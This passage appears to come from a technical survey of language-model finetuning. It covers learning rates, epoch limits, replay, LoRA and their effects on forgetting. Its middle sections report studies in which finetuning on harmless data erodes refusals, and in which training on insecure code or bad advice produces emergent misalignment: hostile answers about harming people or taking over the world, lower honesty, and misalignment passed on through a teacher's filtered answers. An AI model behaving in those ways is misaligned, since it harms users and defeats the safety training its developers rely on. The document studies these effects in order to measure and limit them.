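Stopping early avoids the damage but leaves most of the new facts unlearned. That is fine if the unknown facts are in the dataset by accident. Gekhman and colleagues could remove them without losing accuracy at the best stopping point, and replacing the answers with "I don't know" also reduced overfitting. Neither remedy helps if the goal is to teach those facts. The study used a single model and short answers, so its epoch counts may not carry over to other models or longer responses.

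Later experiments also found that gentle SFT is worse at teaching new facts. Prashant and colleagues' models learned far fewer facts about invented authors with a small peak learning rate than with ordinary SFT, though FINCH avoided most of this shortfall. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that training on varied examples of a fact makes that fact easier for the model to use, and preserves more earlier knowledge when the model learns further facts. Someone limited to one epoch may therefore do better to write several versions of each fact than to repeat one version.

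The evidence on whether SDFT can teach new facts is mixed. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues taught a model about natural disasters from after its training data ended. The model answered 89% of the questions fully correctly when trained with SDFT, compared with 80% with SFT. But *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested SDFT on recent news, and accuracy stayed below 11% on three models. SDFT had the highest general scores of all the methods there, but only because the models had barely learned the task.

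The paper's explanation is that a student with no knowledge of a topic writes wrong answers, and the teacher has to give guidance on those. Accuracy also depended on what the teacher saw. In the disaster experiment, it fell to 75% when the teacher saw only the source article instead of both the article and a worked answer.

A new style of answering can also be hard to teach. Kopiczko and colleagues found that after one epoch of training on long reasoning examples, the model often couldn't finish its responses. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues had trouble using SDFT to teach step-by-step reasoning to a model that didn't already reason that way, because SDFT's teacher tends to answer in the model's existing style.

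Sometimes the training data itself lowers performance on the target task. When Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, was finetuned on medical responses without reasoning, SFT shortened its answers and reduced its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, whereas SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7%. A lower learning rate might have limited the damage from SFT, but the examples still wouldn't have shown the model how to reason about the questions.

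### Choosing settings by gain and retention

Since the drop in target-task performance varies so much between tasks, the practical solution is to test several settings on both the target task and general capabilities, though running general tests on every candidate model can take a lot of compute. Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the training run, but neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved distinguished severe forgetting from mild. The divergence that *RL's Razor* uses is a candidate because it needs only target-task prompts, but Joshi and colleagues don't report testing it.

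Joshi and colleagues found two other ways to save work. The first is to use fewer general tests. Of the 84 possible sets of three categories from the full suite of nine, 23 led to the same choice of settings for science as the full suite did, for both SFT and SDFT. They then used one of the 23, made up of MMLU, mathematics problems and refusals of harmful requests, on tool use and the bar exam, and it again led to the same choices as all nine categories.

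The result was not specific to this set. Of the 23 sets, 12 led to the same choices as the full suite on both of the other tasks, and the rest led to choices whose combined score for gain and retention was at most 1.4 points below the best. Small sets work because most general abilities rise and fall together across settings. They could still miss a loss in one ability, so it makes sense to include a test of any ability the finetuned model will need.

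The second saving is to try fewer settings:

1. Use the smallest batch size, 16, and start with the middle learning rate, 0.00003.
2. If forgetting is more than 2 points, try the middle of the lower rates. Otherwise, try the middle of the higher ones. Continue until there are no rates left to try, which takes three settings.
3. Take the setting with the highest sum of gain and retention, and test the next larger batch size at the same rate. If the sum improves, repeat the search at that batch size. Otherwise, stop.

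For SFT on Qwen2.5-7B, the larger batch never helped, so the search needed to test only 4 of the 21 settings. It found the best compromise on science and tool use, but on the bar exam its choice had a combined score 2.72 points below the best.

The 2-point limit probably explains why the search missed the best compromise on the bar exam. That setting has 9.9 points of forgetting, and a search that moves to lower rates whenever forgetting passes 2 points may never reach it. The limit only determines which rates the search tries, so the final choice can still exceed it. Someone with a strict forgetting limit should instead choose the setting with the highest gain among those that stay within it. For a task like the bar exam, one higher rate is also worth testing, to see how much gain is lost by staying within the limit.

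## Effects on refusals and other aligned behaviour

A smaller learning rate helps a model keep refusing harmful requests, but limiting training to one epoch gives little protection. In one experiment, one epoch of training on harmless data raised the share of harmful requests that a model fully carried out from 0.3% to 16%, or to 34% when the learning rate was 2.5 times as high. Finetuning on data that contains bad behaviour, such as dangerous medical advice, can also make a model behave badly on unrelated topics. This can also happen within one epoch, and whether stopping early prevents it seems to depend mostly on the data.

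### Losing refusals on harmless data

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fully finetuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions with answers from an OpenAI model. They first removed 1,902 safety-related examples. The remaining 50,000 or so were harmless but included almost no refusals.

They then gave the model 330 harmful instructions, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. GPT-4 graded each response from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance with the instruction). The table shows the harm rate, the share of responses graded 5, after one epoch. Before finetuning, the harm rate was 0.3%.

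| Learning rate | Batch size 16 | Batch size 32 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| 0.00005 | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

The higher learning rate roughly doubled the harm rate at every batch size. Smaller batches also tended to do more damage, although batch sizes of 64 and 128 gave almost the same result, differing by a single response at the lower learning rate. An epoch takes about 3,125 steps at batch size 16 and 391 at batch size 128, so the runs with small batches took many more steps. Joshi and colleagues found that smaller batches did not increase forgetting, but their datasets were far smaller and most of their tests measured other abilities.

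The learning rate seems to matter more than the total amount of training. The run at 0.00002 with a batch size of 16 took eight times as many steps as the run at 0.00005 with a batch size of 128. If both used the same type of schedule, the sum of its learning rates over all steps was 3.2 times as large. Yet its harm rate was 23.6%, compared with 34.2% for the other run. This fits Joshi and colleagues' two tool-use runs, in which larger steps also did more damage.

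Neither of these learning rates was especially small. The lower one is four times the lower rate in Zheng and colleagues' one-epoch runs, so the experiment doesn't show how many refusals would remain after finetuning at a small rate.

### What this means for a one-epoch limit

Qi and colleagues also finetuned models on Alpaca for three and five epochs. Besides Llama, they used GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's finetuning service, where the number of epochs was the only training setting they could change.

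| Model | Harm rate before finetuning | After 1 epoch | After 3 epochs | After 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% | 16.7% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% | 27.3% | 23.0% |

Extra epochs did not consistently raise the harm rate, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo they lowered it. By this measure, limiting training to one epoch would not have protected either model, because the damage occurred in the first epoch. For Llama, that epoch took 391 steps, more than many complete finetuning runs, so much of the damage may have occurred early in it.

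The harm rate may understate the damage from later epochs, though. A response must be both harmful and competent to score a 5, and Qi and colleagues suggest that overfitting made the models worse at carrying out harmful instructions. A model that refuses less often but answers badly could then have a lower harm rate. Measuring refusals separately from answer quality would show whether the later epochs reduced refusals further.

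### Safety and task accuracy at two learning rates

Alpaca covers many kinds of instruction, while most finetuning targets a narrow task. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, finetuned three aligned models on seven separate tasks, at learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002. The models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful response, and they measured the change

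$$\Delta\mathrm{ASR}=\mathrm{ASR}(\text{after})-\mathrm{ASR}(\text{before})$$

so a positive number means that the model became less safe.

The higher learning rate made this increase much larger for all three models and on most tasks. It also gave better accuracy on most tasks, so someone who chooses the learning rate by task accuracy alone will often pick the less safe model. But the two rates differ by a factor of ten, so a rate between them might have given most of the accuracy with much less damage.

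The starting model mattered too. On the DirectHarm4 test, Mistral had an attack success rate of 65.5% before finetuning, compared with 12.75% for Llama and 9.5% for Qwen. Mistral became substantially less safe even at the lower learning rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an earlier study underestimated the risk of finetuning on ordinary tasks because it used conservative learning rates and models with stronger safety training.

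Zhang and colleagues also tried adding examples of safe responses to harmful requests. Random examples gave inconsistent results and sometimes made the model less safe. The DataRx method instead selects requests for which the model's own response is furthest from a refusal, as measured by the model's internal activity. When they added 1% of safety examples to the task data, Llama's average attack success rate over the seven tasks was 59.2% with random examples and 13.7% with the selected ones.

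### Emergent misalignment

Finetuning can also damage aligned behaviour by teaching the model something bad that it applies too widely. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then answered unrelated questions with hostile replies, including some about harming people or taking over the world. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after finetuning on narrow, flawed data. This matters outside research because a finetuning dataset may contain insecure code or bad advice that nobody noticed.

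*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. Schreiber and Goldstein trained the open models with LoRA for one epoch on 5,400 code examples, which took 43 steps at a batch size of 128.

The test for misalignment had each model complete 240 unfinished sentences, such as "When humans give me orders I disagree with, I should", three times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10. Each model also had a control copy finetuned on secure code, and it counted as misaligned only if it scored significantly lower than that control. This separates the effect of the insecure code from the damage that any finetuning might do.

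Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both random seeds. Three others became misaligned with one seed.

Testing only refusals after finetuning can miss misalignment. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o refused 98.1% of the harmful requests in a standard test, compared with 99.0% before, but its accuracy on a deception test fell from 51.4% to 26.9%.

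### Stopping before the end of the epoch

Schreiber and Goldstein saved about eight checkpoints per run. For each of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, they looked for the last checkpoint that did not score significantly lower than its control, and measured how much of the insecure-coding skill the model had learned by then.

| Model | Last safe step, out of 43 | Share of the epoch | Share of the coding skill learned |
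|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 8 | 19% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 8 | 19% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 100 | 24 | 56% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 12 | 28% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 84% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 74% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 65% | 87.2% |

In five of the seven runs, the model had learned at least 90% of the skill by the last safe checkpoint. Misalignment emerged late mainly relative to the skill, although Schreiber and Goldstein describe it as emerging late in training. Every model in the table became misaligned before the end of its first epoch, so a one-epoch limit would have prevented none of these cases. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned nearly all of the skill after eight steps, or about 1,000 examples, and the rest of the epoch mostly made it more misaligned.

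Misalignment also came earlier in the aligned models than in the last three models in the table, which appear from their names to be base models. In the four runs that started from aligned models, the last safe step was between 8 and 24.

The exact steps are uncertain. The search went backwards from the final checkpoint until it reached one that did not differ significantly from the control. A real but small difference can fail to reach significance, so some of these checkpoints may already have been slightly misaligned. Checkpoints from a longer schedule are also an imperfect guide to shorter runs.

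Stopping early may sometimes only hide misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein retested two early-stopped models with system prompts that encouraged bad behaviour. With one of these prompts, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, fairly close to its control (36%) and far below the fully trained model (74%). Qwen3-235B did so 43% to 48% of the time, much closer to the fully trained model (52% to 53%) than to its control (21% to 27%).

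Truthfulness and the other behaviour did not always decline together. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell significantly in 13 runs, and stopping early would have avoided this in 11 of them while keeping 99% of the coding skill on average. In the other two, truthfulness fell before the model had learned 6% of the skill. Of the 15 runs with either problem, only five had both, so testing for one problem can miss the other.

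### Medical advice and a lower learning rate

Stopping early was much less useful when the training data resembled the behaviour being tested. Schreiber and Goldstein finetuned the 12 open models on reckless medical advice, and all became misaligned. The last safe step was between 1 and 4 in 11 of the models, but DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had no safe checkpoint.

At those last safe steps, the training loss had completed only 39% of its eventual drop on average, and no model had reached 90%. Schreiber and Goldstein's explanation is that advice that endangers patients overlaps directly with test questions about harm and safety, while insecure code relates to them only indirectly.

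Part of the contrast may arise because learning was measured by performance on held-out examples for code, but by training loss for medical advice. The loss can keep falling after a skill has levelled off, so reaching 90% of the drop in loss may be harder than reaching 90% of the skill. This can't explain the whole contrast, because the last safe steps were also much earlier for medical advice.

The study tested a lower learning rate only on GPT-4o, because OpenAI's finetuning service does not provide intermediate checkpoints. Reducing the learning rate to 3% of the default shrank the gap between the insecure-code model and its control from 2.38 to 0.56 points on the 10-point scale. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment, while the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. The result is direct evidence that a small learning rate can limit emergent misalignment, but it comes from one reduced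 rate on one model.

### Misalignment from harmless-looking answers

A model can also become misaligned by training on harmless-looking answers from another model. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, measured how this effect, which researchers call subliminal learning, grows from epoch to epoch. The experiment had three stages:

1. They finetuned an aligned model for one epoch on 4,100 harmful examples of a single kind, such as bad medical advice. This model became the teacher.
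2. The teacher answered 240 harmless prompts five times each. Gemini 2.5 Flash then removed any answers that seemed misaligned or incoherent.
3. A fresh copy of the original aligned model, the student, trained on the remaining answers for three epochs.

The table shows how often the students' answers were misaligned but coherent, averaged over teachers trained on different kinds of harmful data.

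| Student | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 31.9% | 33.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 25.1% | 30.5% | 31.2% |

In the first epoch, which took at most 150 steps, Llama reached 95% of its final rate and Qwen reached 80%. Stopping after one epoch would therefore have reduced the rate only a little for Llama and only slightly more for Qwen.

These figures may be close to the worst case, because Askin and colleagues tried six learning rates and reported the best run, which probably means the run with the most misalignment. They say the results were similar for learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0003, so lowering the rate within that range would not have reduced misalignment much.

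On-policy training did not protect the students either. When each student wrote its own answers and the teacher only scored the tokens, Llama's misalignment rate after three epochs was 42.2%, compared with 33.5% for SFT. On-policy training can limit forgetting, but here it trained the student to imitate a misaligned teacher.

The epoch-by-epoch figures apply only to students, which did not train directly on harmful examples. Askin and colleagues trained the teachers directly on such examples for just one epoch, after which the Llama teachers gave misaligned answers 52% of the time on average.

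In most cases, one epoch of finetuning on good answers brought a misaligned model's misalignment rate close to zero, even when the good answers covered a different kind of task from the harmful examples.

### Learning-rate schedules and training loss

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether a different learning rate schedule could teach a narrow harmful task with less misalignment. They finetuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using LoRA for about 300 steps. They compared ordinary cosine decay, cosine decay with restarts and three cyclic schedules, in which the learning rate repeatedly rises and falls. Warmup lasted 5 to 80 steps.

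They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a higher alignment score than the other. The size of the largest such advantage, on a scale of 0 to 100, depended heavily on the number of test questions:

| Test questions | Largest advantage, in points |
|---|---|
| 24 | 10 to 19 |
| 200 or more | 1.5 to 4 |

The advantage shrank as the number of questions grew, so most of it was probably chance. No schedule gave meaningfully better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. Runs with a lower loss tended to be more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.84 between loss and alignment on the largest set of questions. This is similar to the nearly linear relation between forgetting and finetuning loss that Kalajdzievski found.

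The experiment is only weak evidence about cosine decay, because Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues did not compare it with a constant learning rate. The training curves they show also cover a narrow range of learning rates, 0.00001 and 0.00003. Rofin and colleagues found that higher learning rates reduced general ability more at equal training loss, but they measured the loss of old abilities, not the spread of newly learned behaviour.

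### Why these results differ

These studies seem to disagree about whether a model can learn a flawed task without becoming misaligned, but they used different data, models and measures.

| Study | Training data | Affected models, billions of weights | Measure | When misalignment appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Goldstein, code | Insecure code | 30 to 671 | Score compared with a control | After step 8 to 36 of 43 |
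| Schreiber and Goldstein, medical | Reckless medical advice | 4 to 671 | Score compared with the same model's control | After step 4 at the latest |
| Askin and colleagues, students | Filtered answers from a misaligned teacher | 8 and 14 | Share of misaligned but coherent answers | Mostly in the first of three epochs |
| Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues | Risky financial advice | 32 | Average alignment score | Increasingly as the training loss fell |

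The results are compatible if the gap between learning the task and becoming misaligned depends on the data. A model can master insecure coding while its training loss is still falling. Training past that point may add misalignment but hardly any skill, and stopping early avoids that misalignment. With medical or financial advice, the task itself is to give harmful answers, so the model has much less to learn before it starts giving them on other topics.

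The type of data also seems to matter more than the size of the model. Models with as few as 4 billion parameters became misaligned on both random seeds when finetuned on bad advice, but only models with more than 200 billion did when finetuned on insecure code.

In every experiment that measured misalignment during training, much of it appeared within the first epoch. Someone finetuning on data that might be flawed should therefore test several checkpoints within that epoch, using both refusal tests and questions unrelated to the task.

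### Prolonged training

Long training can also defeat a method designed to block misalignment directly. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, identified a small set of internal features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that control misaligned behaviour. Strengthening one of these features made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. (For some features, the directions were reversed.) They then finetuned the original model with an extra penalty:

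$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \max\left(0,\;z_k-z_k^{\text{base}}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $z_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ in the model during training, $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its strength in the original model on the same text, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty applies only when a feature becomes stronger than it was in the original model or, for features with the reversed direction, when it becomes weaker.

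At one setting of $\lambda$, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average over six kinds of harmful data. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 points, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued finetuning for much longer, misalignment returned. Their evidence suggests that the model had begun to produce the same behaviour through other features or layers. Limiting training length may therefore still be useful alongside such a method.

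## Comparison with LoRA, replay and other methods

Replay, which mixes general data into the finetuning data, comes closest to replacing a small learning rate. In small models it prevented most of the forgetting that high rates cause, although a lower rate still helped. LoRA is less dependable. It often forgets less than full finetuning when researchers choose learning rates by target-task performance alone, but the advantage can disappear when they also consider lower rates.

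| Method | What it changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The training data | General text, and more computation per step |
| LoRA | Which weights can move | Its own learning rate, usually much higher |
| Weight penalty | The loss | The original weights and a penalty strength |
| Weight averaging | The finished model | The original weights and a mixing ratio |
| Sharpness-aware training | The gradient behind each step | About twice the computation per step |

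### How replay works

Replay adds a second term to the finetuning loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{replay}}$$

The simplest replay term is the ordinary next-token loss on general text. Another is the KL divergence between the original and finetuned models' predictions on that text. The KL term penalizes only departures from the original predictions, regardless of how well those predictions fit the text.

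The two terms are closely related when the original model $\pi_0$ writes the replay text itself:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_0}\left[\log\pi_0(x)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_0}\left[\log\pi_\theta(x)\right]$$

The first expectation doesn't depend on the finetuned weights $\theta$. The second, with its minus sign, is the next-token loss on text sampled from $\pi_0$. The KL term and this loss therefore push the weights in the same direction on average. The KL term gives less noisy gradients because it compares the probabilities of every possible next token, not just the sampled one.

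Martin Marek and colleagues tested both versions in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They pretrained a model with 205 million weights on educational web text, then finetuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics until the validation loss began to rise. The KL term gave the least forgetting, whether the replay text was real pretraining data or text generated by the model. The next-token loss was only slightly worse.

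### Replay at high learning rates

Marek and colleagues also varied the learning rate. They pretrained models with 6 million weights on English and finetuned them on Spanish, stopping each run at the same Spanish loss. Lower rates caused less forgetting of English, both with and without replay. When the rate was already low, halving it doubled the number of steps but barely reduced forgetting.

With replay, a model could train at a high learning rate, reach the target loss much sooner and avoid most of the forgetting that rate would otherwise cause. To save time, each batch combined English and Spanish text and used a single loss. Because every run reached the same target loss, the comparison is fairer than most. But the runs had no learning-rate decay because their length wasn't known in advance, and decay might have reduced the forgetting at high rates.

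With a few thousand examples, a slower run takes little extra compute, and a small learning rate is the simpler choice. But if training is limited to one epoch, the model can't take the extra steps that a small rate requires, so replay with a somewhat higher rate may be a better way to learn the task.

### Replay for an aligned model

Developers of open models rarely publish their pretraining data, so replay text often has to come from another source. Marek and colleagues finetuned the aligned model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. To get replay text, they prompted the model with only the marker that opens a document. It produced text resembling pretraining data, including the start of a medical paper, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. They also tried public training data from Olmo 3 as a substitute.

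The KL term almost eliminated forgetting with either source. The next-token loss on the Olmo 3 data caused more forgetting than finetuning without replay. Their likely explanation is that this loss made the model learn another unfamiliar kind of text, whereas the KL term only trained it to keep its predictions.

They measured forgetting with three multiple-choice tests, including MMLU. An aligned model's ability to follow instructions and its refusals are often more fragile than what these tests measure, and replaying ordinary documents may not protect them. Replaying conversations and refusals would protect them more directly. In the DataRx experiments, adding 1% of well-chosen safety examples greatly reduced the damage to refusals.

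### How much replay data is enough

A very small share of general data can be enough to protect a base model's pretraining loss. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, finetuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on 12 kinds of text. Pretraining data made up between 0% and 5% of the mix. They evaluated each run at its lowest validation loss and described the pretraining loss after finetuning with

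$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pt}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pt}}^{0}+A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\left((1+Bp)N\right)^{\alpha}}+E$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pt}}^{0}$ is the loss before finetuning, $D$ is the number of distinct finetuning tokens, $N$ is the number of weights and $p$ is the share of pretraining data. The other letters are constants fitted to each kind of text. Forgetting grows with the amount of finetuning data because the model trains longer before its validation loss reaches the minimum. Larger models forget less.

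The benefit of replay depends on $B$ and $\alpha$. A 1% share multiplies the middle term by $(1+0.01B)^{-\alpha}$, which gives these reductions with the fitted constants:

| Finetuning text | $B$ | $\alpha$ | Reduction in the middle term from 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 9,135 | 0.74 | 96% |
| Code from GitHub | 1,512 | 0.61 | 82% |
| English Wikipedia | 287 | 0.53 | 51% |

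Replay helped most where the new text differed most from the pretraining data. It hardly changed the loss on the target text, and sometimes lowered it when finetuning data was scarce. In one typical run, the model had trained on only about 600,000 tokens of replayed pretraining data when it reached its lowest validation loss.

Adding more pretraining data to the mix doesn't remove the constant $E$, which is 0.05 or 0.06 for every kind of text. Bethune and colleagues attribute $E$ to their fixed finetuning learning rate, which was higher than the rate at the end of pretraining and undid some of the benefit of the original decay. If they are right, replay and learning-rate decay address different parts of the damage. But Bethune and colleagues didn't test a decaying rate, and they compared learning rates for only one model size and one kind of text.

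### When the model has no spare capacity

Replay can't prevent forgetting if the model lacks the capacity to hold both the old material and the new. Marek and colleagues showed this with small models pretrained on very different amounts of text. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, but at 17,000 tokens per weight, every gain in Spanish came with some loss in English. When a strong KL term protected the old predictions, some small or heavily pretrained models failed to reach the target loss within 100 epochs.

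This account of overtraining differs from the one based on sharpness, but both could be true. Most of these models had at most 46 million weights, so the results don't show how close a typical 8-billion-weight model is to its limit.

### What LoRA changes

LoRA keeps each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains two small matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

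If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times k$. The rank $r$ is usually far smaller than $d$ or $k$. The scaling factor $\alpha$ is unrelated to the exponent above. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA with rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

LoRA's rank limits how many independent directions the weight change can have, but not how far the weights can move in those directions. LoRA therefore still needs a suitable learning rate. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), LoRA generally forgot less than full finetuning even when both fit the new task equally well, but at large learning rates it forgot more. The models that forgot more had many "intruder dimensions", which are strong directions in the weight matrices that the original model lacked.

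### LoRA and training length

The best-known comparison is *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). Biderman, Portes and colleagues finetuned Llama-2-7B, a base model, on programming or mathematics questions, with a separate run and its own cosine schedule for each number of epochs. The table shows the average accuracy of the models trained on programming on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science.

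| Method | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 8 epochs | 16 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 65.3% | 64.8% | 65.2% | 64.6% | 60.9% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 65.5% | 65.9% | 63.1% | 55.2% | 51.7% |
| Full finetuning | 59.5% | 57.9% | 51.2% | 44.6% | 41.4% |

At that learning rate, full finetuning caused more forgetting in one epoch than rank-16 LoRA did in 16, so limiting training to one epoch could not replace LoRA. But LoRA didn't always prevent forgetting over longer training either. The rank-256 model lost almost 14 points between the first epoch and the sixteenth.

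Rank 16 also limited learning. After four epochs, the rank-16 model solved 35.8% of the HumanEval programming problems, compared with 49.8% for the rank-256 model. Full finetuning took eight epochs to reach 49.7%, and the resulting model scored 18.5 points lower on the general tests than the four-epoch rank-256 model.

On mathematics, full finetuning had a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than LoRA. After two epochs, it scored 64.1% on GSM8K and 59.9% on the general tests. After four epochs, rank-256 LoRA had the same general score but only 62.5% on GSM8K. On a broad instruction dataset, full finetuning also forgot less than LoRA after two epochs, but more after six.

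Biderman and colleagues tried several learning rates for each method but chose among them by target-task score. On programming, two other full-finetuning rates came within 10% of the best score. If either was lower than the chosen rate, it might have preserved more general ability with little loss in programming score.

### LoRA when researchers tune both sides

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* by comparing results at every learning rate in their sweeps, including checkpoints saved during training. They finetuned GPT-2, with 123 million weights, on mathematics, programming and everyday instructions. For every LoRA checkpoint, they found a full-finetuning checkpoint that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. When they kept only the learning rate with the best target-task result for each method, they reproduced Biderman and colleagues' pattern.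 Full finetuning can also "learn less and forget less" at a lower learning rate.

They found the same advantage for full finetuning when they trained Llama-2-7B for one epoch on mathematics. Biderman and colleagues had already found full finetuning preferable on the same dataset, so this result is weaker support than it seems. Programming, where LoRA had its clearest advantage, remains untested at the 7B size with a full range of learning rates.

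The epoch experiments by O'Neill and colleagues bear more directly on aligned behaviour. LoRA and full finetuning lost IFEval accuracy at similar rates in these experiments. In one-epoch runs, LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full finetuning's improvement in validation loss.

| Study | How it set the learning rates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues, programming | Best target score for each method | LoRA forgot less |
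| Biderman and colleagues, mathematics | Best target score for each method | Full finetuning had a slightly better trade-off |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Lowest validation loss for each method | Similar loss of instruction-following |
| Marek and colleagues, mathematics | 0.00001 for every method | LoRA learned less and forgot more |
| Liu and colleagues | Compared all rates in a sweep | Full finetuning had a better trade-off |

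Marek and colleagues' comparison is unfair to LoRA because it trained LoRA at a learning rate that suited full finetuning but was a hundredth of the best LoRA rate in O'Neill and colleagues' sweep. Lin and colleagues' medical-calculation experiments had the same problem. Tuning the learning rate can matter even when forgetting isn't at issue. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a better rate raised LoRA's accuracy at classifying unsafe prompts by 1.9 points, which turned an inconclusive comparison with full finetuning into evidence that the two methods were equivalent.

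Other recent results suggest that LoRA doesn't reliably protect a model from forgetting. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) compared the methods on two versions of a dataset based on clinical guidelines. LoRA lowered IFEval accuracy by 11.1 and 14.1 points, while full finetuning lowered it by 3.9 and 10.4. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), nine epochs of rank-8 LoRA reduced performance on two programming benchmarks more than full finetuning did.

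Among six methods that train few weights, LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of the 12 settings tested in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026).

### Weight penalties and averaging

A weight penalty adds a term such as $\lambda\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ to the loss, where $\theta_0$ are the original weights. This discourages large changes to the weights by the same amount in every direction. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) instead uses a small sample of general data to estimate which changes would do the most harm, and penalises those more heavily. This kept accuracy on the original tasks about 4 points higher than ordinary LoRA did. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting further but also made the model learn less, or learn more slowly, much as a lower learning rate does.

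Ordinary weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, does little to limit forgetting. In the programming experiments of Biderman and colleagues, models trained with weight decay learned and forgot about as much as those trained without it.

Weight averaging is applied after training. *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested one such method, Wise-FT, on a Llama 2 7B model that had been trained to follow instructions and then trained on a second instruction dataset. The second round lowered the model's average on general tests from 51.9% to 45.2%, and averaging raised it to 51.0%. But averaging can also undo what the model has just learned, as in Lin and colleagues' experiments, where it removed much of the gain on medical calculations.

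### Flat minima and the choice of optimizer

Li and colleagues also used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) during finetuning itself. In the same experiment, the model trained with SAM scored 52.2% on the general tests, slightly above its starting point. However, they trained it for one epoch and the ordinary model for two, to match the amount of computation, so some of the benefit may come from the shorter run. Because SAM doubles the computation per step, it would also be useful to compare it with ordinary training that takes twice as many steps at half the learning rate.

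The optimizer may matter too, but the evidence conflicts. O'Neill and colleagues fully finetuned Qwen3-8B with AdamW and with Muon. Muon reached flatter solutions and kept IFEval accuracy 9 points higher on average, with similar performance on the target tasks. However, they compared only one checkpoint per optimizer on each dataset, chosen by validation loss, so a gentler AdamW run might have matched Muon's IFEval accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that models forgot least when finetuned with the same optimizer as in pretraining, so AdamW did better than Muon on Llama-2-7B, which was pretrained with AdamW.

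### Combining these methods with gentle settings

Replay is the best-supported method to combine with a small learning rate, since Marek and colleagues found that lower rates reduced forgetting even with replay. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), replay with data resembling the original training data cut forgetting to about a third without reducing learning. Adding a small KL penalty almost eliminated the remaining forgetting but slightly reduced performance on the new task.

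LoRA also works with one epoch and cosine decay, but the learning rate has to be small compared with the usual rates for LoRA rather than those for full finetuning. Freezing the bottom layer is also easy to add, and it improved retention in Zheng and colleagues' one-epoch runs at a low learning rate.

Combining methods doesn't always help. Li and colleagues describe SAM as complementary to replay and weight averaging, and adding it improved both. But SAM with replay scored 51.1% and SAM with averaging 52.0%, both slightly below SAM alone. SAM alone had already restored the model's original score, so there was little left to gain.

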